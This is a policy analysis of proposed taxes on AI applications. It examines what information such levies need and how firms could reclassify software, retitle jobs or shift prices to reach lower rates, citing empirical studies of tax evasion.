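- A discussion draft from June 2026, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), has sections on disclosures under the law that requires advance notice of mass layoffs, on detailed job forecasts for "AI-sensitive occupations", and on a forecasting prize.
- One of the federal bills summarised by the American Action Forum, a think tank, would set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to monitor displacement.
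- H.R. 10044 would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary jobs.

The last of these is the most useful for judging exposure scores, because layoff records alone would omit a worker whose hours fall from 40 to 25.

Employers' explanations for job cuts are also unreliable. An executive may blame AI for cuts caused by falling sales because that sounds better to investors, but would have a reason not to mention AI if doing so led to a tax. Since 2025, New York State has asked companies to say on their mass-layoff notices whether automation played a part, but this also relies on employers' accounts. It would help to compare their answers with payroll records, which show when the cuts came and whether sales had fallen.

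Even if employers reported honestly, their reports wouldn't be enough to set different tax rates for different kinds of AI. Suppose employers attribute 5,000 lost customer-service jobs to AI, and spent a total of $200 million on agents that answer calls and $100 million on coaching tools. If the agents caused every loss, they should be taxed at a high rate and the coaching tools shouldn't be taxed. If the losses were proportional to spending, both should be taxed at the same rate. The totals are consistent with both cases. To distinguish them, a report would have to name the occupation, the software, and what the employer paid for it. With several years of such reports, economists could also regress the harm from each kind of application on its exposure score and get the R-squared that a tax authority needs.

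### Who holds the information

The levies governments could run soonest are based on numbers that a company or agency already records for its own purposes. The table compares them with levies that depend on the use or effect of AI.

| Levy | Rate | Does the rate vary by use? | Information needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's 2017 credit cut | Credit lower by up to 2 points | No, by company size | Spending on automation equipment | The buyer, in its tax records |
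| H.R. 10044, on AI companies | Larger of 2% of token value and 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Only through exemptions for some research and nonprofit use | Tokens, their market price, revenue, unemployment | AI companies; the Bureau of Labor Statistics for unemployment |
| H.R. 10044, on users of open-weight models | Not separately stated | Yes, applies only if the model cuts workforce costs | Tokens processed; payroll with and without the model | The user, except for payroll without the model, which nobody observes |
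| Token tax (Irwin and colleagues) | None recommended | Business use exempt | Billed tokens; whether the buyer is a final consumer | AI companies, checked by cloud companies |
| Salinas's electricity tax | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | No | Electricity use | Electricity companies and data-centre operators |
| Sanders's tax on shares | 50%, once | No | AI receipts and ownership | The companies taxed |
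| Unemployment insurance | Set by each state, up to a cap | No, by past layoffs | Benefits paid to former employees | State agencies |
| Blanchard and Tirole's layoff tax | Equal to the benefits paid | No | Benefits paid to each dismissed worker | State agencies |
| Tax on layoffs caused by AI | None proposed in these bills | Yes, by cause of layoff | Why each job ended | Employers, who may not know or say |
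| Levy based on exposure scores | None proposed in these bills | Yes | Each product's tasks; the work that buyers hand over; the resulting losses | Vendors and buyers hold parts of the first two; nobody yet records the last by product |

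## How firms would reclassify AI applications

Vendors and buyers would supply most of the facts used to apply an application-specific levy, and both would gain by describing a high-rate use as a low-rate one. Suppose the levy is 10% on AI that answers customers by itself and 2% on AI that helps a representative answer them. A company that spends $1 million a year on an answering agent would owe $100,000, but only $20,000 if it got the same software into the lower class. It would therefore save money by relabelling the software if doing so cost less than $80,000 a year.

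Reclassifying an AI application often costs little, and the cost hardly grows with the amount spent on the application. It might take a lawyer's opinion, a new product description or a minor change to the software. A dental practice that spends $5,000 on an AI agent would save $400 and probably not bother. A vendor with 1,000 customers who spend $50,000 each could make the change once and save them a combined $4 million a year. Vendors would therefore probably do most of the reclassifying, and they could use the lower rate as a selling point.

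Firms can easily relabel a product to get a lower tax rate when the products on either side of the tax line are alike, as an AI agent and a coaching tool are. Unfortunately, the line between automating and assisting also has the best evidence behind it, since young people's employment fell with automating uses of Claude but not with assisting ones.

### Goods renamed at the border

Customs records can be used to measure relabelling unusually directly, because two governments record the same trade and only one taxes it. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Fisman and Wei (2003) compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong for 1,663 products in 1998. The gap was about 3% larger for each extra percentage point of Chinese tax on a product.

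Importers could have produced this gap by understating prices, hiding goods or declaring them as something else. To distinguish these explanations, Fisman and Wei looked at the tax on similar products in the same narrow customs class. Among products taxed at the same rate, the gap was larger when similar products were taxed less, as one would expect if importers were declaring one product as another. After accounting for this, they found no evidence that importers under-reported the total quantity of goods, which suggests that customs officers counted the goods under other names.

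Furniture is the clearest example. In 1996, Chinese tax rates within narrow classes of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the evasion gap was 64% higher for the items with the highest rates than for those with the lowest. After China adopted uniform furniture rates in 1997, this difference in evasion shrank to about 3%. Fisman and Wei offer this as an anecdote, without a comparison group, but it fits their results for other goods.

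Relabelling on this scale could cancel the benefit of setting different rates. In the four-application example, rates of 5 and 15 cents per dollar did better than a single rate of 10. If half the spending on both the coaching tool and the customer-service agent moved into the low-rate class, the two-rate schedule would do no better than the single rate. If only the agent's vendor relabelled, moving a third of the spending on the agent would be enough to cancel the benefit, because the agent does the most harm.

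Fisman and Wei's estimates suggest that firms could reach those levels. With the tax on similar products held constant, each additional point of tax was associated with a gap between reported exports and imports that was 5.3 to 8.3 log points larger. If AI spending responded as strongly, a 10-point difference in rates would remove 41% to 56% of the spending from the high-rate class. This rough comparison could overstate reclassification, because Chinese importers in the 1990s may have taken more risks than American software buyers would, and some of the missing value came from understated prices. On the other hand, software may be easier to misclassify than imported goods, which customs officers can physically inspect.

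### Spending renamed as research

Companies also relabel their spending when a tax break depends on its purpose. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied a programme that cuts a company's income tax rate to 15% if its research spending exceeds a set share of its sales. Since 2008 the standard rate has been 25%, and the threshold has been 3% of sales for large companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones.

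Suppose a large company has sales of 300 million yuan and profits of 30 million. It spends 7.5 million on research but needs to spend 9 million to qualify for a tax cut. If it records 1.5 million of ordinary management costs as research, its tax bill falls by 3 million yuan, even though it has done no additional research.

Chen and his co-authors could detect this because Chinese accounts list research as one kind of administrative expense. In companies' tax returns, other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the thresholds where reported research jumped. Using a model fitted to these patterns, they estimate that 24.2% of the reported research was relabelled spending and the rest was real. The programme did lead companies to do more research.

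Companies in China found it much harder to invent an expense than to rename one, because the country's value-added tax gives the authorities an invoice from the other party to each transaction. Under an AI levy, invoices could likewise prove that a company bought $1 million of AI and from whom, but not what its staff did with it.

The American gas guzzler tax falls in steps as a car's fuel-economy rating rises. In *Car Notches* (2012), James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found that manufacturers adjusted their cars slightly to land just on the favourable side of such steps. A higher tax rate for software that scores above 0.5 would give vendors a similar reason to remove features until a product scored just below 0.5.

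### Products built around the line

*A characteristics approach to optimal taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) collects cases in which a tax boundary led manufacturers to create new products. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles less than cars, manufacturers introduced a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. Chile taxed panel trucks less than cars, and a panel truck with windows and upholstered back seats soon came on the market. American manufacturers avoided an excise tax on arrow shafts of 18 inches or more by making shafts 17.9 inches long.

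An AI vendor could also get its software reclassified by adding an approval button. Suppose the levy counts software as assistance when a person approves each reply before it goes out. The vendor could add a screen on which a clerk approves 500 replies at a time. If the clerk earns $30 an hour and spends an hour a week on this, the company using the software pays $1,560 a year in wages and saves $80,000 in tax. Customers get the same replies as before, and the representatives still lose their jobs.

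Gillitzer and colleagues nevertheless favour writing tax rules in terms of a product's characteristics. Such rules automatically assign a rate to new products, which a list of named products would not cover. This matters especially for AI, where a list would be out of date within months. Rules for AI could depend on whether a person approves each reply, whether the software runs overnight without staff, or whether the vendor charges per user or per finished task.

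In their model, buyers whose preferred product lies just above the line between two tax rates switch to one just below it, and products slightly above the line disappear from the market. A government that can't set a separate rate for every product should usually accept some of this distortion in order to have different rates. But it should put the line where few buyers would switch, and set the rates closer together than it would if no one switched.

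Customer-service software has no natural place to draw a line between assisting workers and automating their tasks. Some products suggest a reply, some send it after approval or a short delay, and others send it with no human review. A vendor can often move a product between these categories by changing a setting. The line is easier to draw for trucks, because a truck either has somebody in the cab or doesn't.

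### Routes open to AI buyers

A company can buy a general-purpose model and decide what to use it for afterwards. At the time of sale there is no specific use to classify, so the company can declare whichever use has the lowest tax rate.

The United States taxes diesel fuel for road vehicles but not identical fuel for other uses, which creates the same difficulty. Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, examined a federal rule of October 1993 that made enforcement much cheaper by requiring distributors to add red dye to untaxed diesel. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimate that before the rule, a 10% increase in the tax rate raised revenue by 6%, but would have raised it by 8.5% without evasion. After the rule, sales of kerosene and jet fuel rose, apparently because evaders switched to these undyed alternatives.

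The closest AI equivalent of the dye that marks untaxed diesel would be a restricted version of a model, such as one that works only inside a program for viewing medical scans. The restriction has to be technical, because a company that promises to use an ordinary access key only for modelling storm damage can still use it to answer customers. Firms could get around the restriction by using models that anyone can download, much as diesel tax evaders turned to kerosene.

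When a contract covers several products, companies could reduce their tax by shifting the price from one product to another, without misdescribing what any of them does. Suppose a vendor sells an answering agent worth $800,000, taxed at 10%, and an analytics package worth $200,000, taxed at 2%, for a combined $1 million. The correct tax is $84,000, but if the invoice reverses the two prices, the tax falls to $36,000. An auditor would have to show what each product would have cost by itself, which is difficult when the vendor never sells them separately.

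Firms could also lower their tax by changing job titles, because exposure scores are assigned to occupations. If the rate depends on whose work the software does, a call centre could retitle its customer service representatives as technical support staff when that occupation has a lower score. Pay scales and union contracts would limit this in some workplaces. Widespread retitling would also distort the evidence used to set the tax. If employers retitled a tenth of all representatives, official statistics would show a 10% fall in the occupation's employment, and a tax authority might mistake this for job loss and raise the rate.

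A company that runs a model in-house has no seller and so no invoice to tax. If a vendor charges $1 million for an agent and the levy adds $100,000, a company that could run its own for $1.05 million would do so, and the economy would use an extra $50,000 of resources. Faivre and Cen expect companies that only use AI to be unlikely to build their own from scratch as long as the tax is low, but these companies could download an open-weight model instead, and a rate of 10% may not be low. Faivre and Cen suggest adding an excise tax on data centres, which would reach in-house use but, like Salinas's electricity tax, couldn't vary by application.

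A company could also avoid the tax by buying from abroad. Several proposals would collect the tax where customers use the AI, which helps if the foreign vendor registers and files returns. It doesn't help if the company buys a finished service. For example, a foreign contractor that uses an AI agent to answer American callers sells call handling, which isn't taxed. The company's own call representatives lose their jobs just as they would if it had installed the agent itself, but it pays no tax on the automation.

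The remaining route is to get an occupation's score lowered, which is legal and benefits a whole industry at once. If vendors sell $500 million a year of software for one occupation and the levy is 22 cents per dollar of sales for each full point of exposure, lowering the score by 0.1 saves them $11 million a year. That would pay for many studies disputing parts of the method, such as the integration weight or the time shares. The workers who benefit from a higher score are numerous and scattered, and few of them would know it was being revised. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that corporate lobbying is associated with lower effective tax rates. AI companies, which would owe some of the tax, would also have an unusual advantage because many scores depend on their models as raters or on their usage records.

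### How the defences would hold up

Auditors could read usage logs, which record what people asked an AI system and what it did. A random sample of only 400 conversations would estimate the share of high-rate use to within about five percentage points, an error worth $4,000 in tax on a $1 million contract. But each conversation may contain a customer's bank details, a patient's symptoms or a lawyer's advice, and vendors would have to keep records that their customers might prefer them to delete. The vendor could instead sort the conversations with its own software and report only totals. That would protect privacy, but it would leave the classification to a party that gains from a low rate.

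Logs are most useful for detecting crude false declarations. They would show that software a company declared as storm modelling was answering customers. If the auditor asked for the times, the logs would also show a clerk approving 500 replies in a minute. They can't show whether a person would otherwise have done the work, and a company that runs its own model controls the logs.

Audits also have to catch relabelling often enough to deter it. Suppose relabelling $1 million of use costs $10,000, and a company that is caught pays the $80,000 of tax it avoided plus a 20% fine. Relabelling is then profitable on average unless the chance of being caught exceeds 73%. If the fine equals the unpaid tax, the chance still has to exceed 44%.

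Judging by Chinese furniture, reducing the number of rates works better. A levy could put all customer-service software in one class, which would remove any reward for calling an agent a coaching tool. But employers would then pay the same rate on a tool that helps novice representatives as on one that replaces representatives. A milder option is to keep two rates but move them closer together. Halving the best spread would halve the reward for relabelling, from $80,000 to $40,000 in the example, and would still achieve three-quarters of the possible gain if no firm relabelled.

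Under H.R. 10044, AI companies pay on the larger of two bases, token value or revenue. This rule guards only against sellers who redefine their tokens. Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, suggested a similar safeguard that counts both tokens and computing power. All of these bases measure how much AI a company sells, so they don't change when a buyer relabels an agent as a coaching tool.

Faivre and Cen suggest basing liability on how companies market their products, since a vendor that plays down its product to avoid tax may lose sales. A legislature could adapt this idea by classifying each use twice, once from a sample of logs and once from the vendor's advertising, and charging the higher of the two rates. A vendor that tells investors its agent replaces call centre staff would struggle to convince the tax authority that the agent coaches them. Gillitzer and colleagues note that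 Ontario's sales tax already does something similar by taxing wafers "specifically packaged and marketed to compete with chocolate bars".

Charging the higher rate whenever two classifications disagree would catch more evasion but also overtax more honest companies. If each classification misses a fifth of high-rate uses and the errors are independent, only 4% of those uses escape the higher rate. If each also wrongly flags a tenth of low-rate uses, 19% of those uses are overtaxed. Vendors would also soon learn to advertise more carefully to avoid the higher rate.

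If companies bore the burden of proof, they would pay the 10% rate by default and 2% only if they showed that their use qualified. Companies already have the evidence, so they can prove this at the lowest cost. But if proof costs $5,000, providing it would save money only for companies with more than $62,500 a year in taxed spending. Companies that spend less would pay 10% even on harmless uses, much as strict eligibility tests keep some people who qualify from claiming benefits.

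Chen and his co-authors still give a reason to expect some benefit from a default high rate with an application process. Companies had to apply for the Chinese tax cut and pass a special audit, so the authorities could concentrate on fewer companies, and relabelling cost more than it would have under a credit open to everyone. Even so, nearly a quarter of the reported research was relabelled. A default high rate would probably make it harder to reclassify applications through general-purpose models and mixed contracts. It would do little about in-house models or services from abroad, because the authority may not know that companies are using them.

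### Uses that outsiders can see

A separate rate is most likely to survive where someone other than the taxpayer can see how the application is used, the use stays the same after purchase, and no similar product has a lower rate. The judgments in the table are rough.

| Application | Who else can see the use | Cheapest route to a low rate | Could it bear its own rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless trucks | Vehicle registries, police, other drivers | Put an attendant in the cab | Yes |
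| Automated sales calls | Phone companies, the people called | Describe the calls as surveys or reminders | Yes, with some disputes |
| Scan-marking tool for radiologists | The regulator that clears it for a stated use | None that is cheap, since a new medical use needs new clearance | Yes, but a low one |
| Customer-service agent | Callers, if they can tell | Add an approval button | Only the same rate as coaching tools |
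| Coaching tool for representatives | Nobody outside the call centre | Already low if assistance is | Only the same rate as agents |
| Invoice-processing software | Nobody outside the company | Bundle it into an accounting package | No |
| General-purpose chatbot | The vendor, in part | Choose the use after buying | No |

Governments could tax medical software at a reduced rate with little risk of abuse, because a vendor who wanted that rate for an AI call-centre agent would need a medical regulator to clear the agent. The reduced rate would lower the tax on a useful product, but it wouldn't save any call-centre jobs.

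Driverless trucks are the best candidate for a high tax rate. The cheapest way for a company to avoid the tax is to keep a worker in the cab, which preserves a job, though perhaps a worse-paid one. A tax authority could charge by the mile, using records that trucking companies and regulators already keep, and wouldn't need to know what share of a driver's tasks software can perform.
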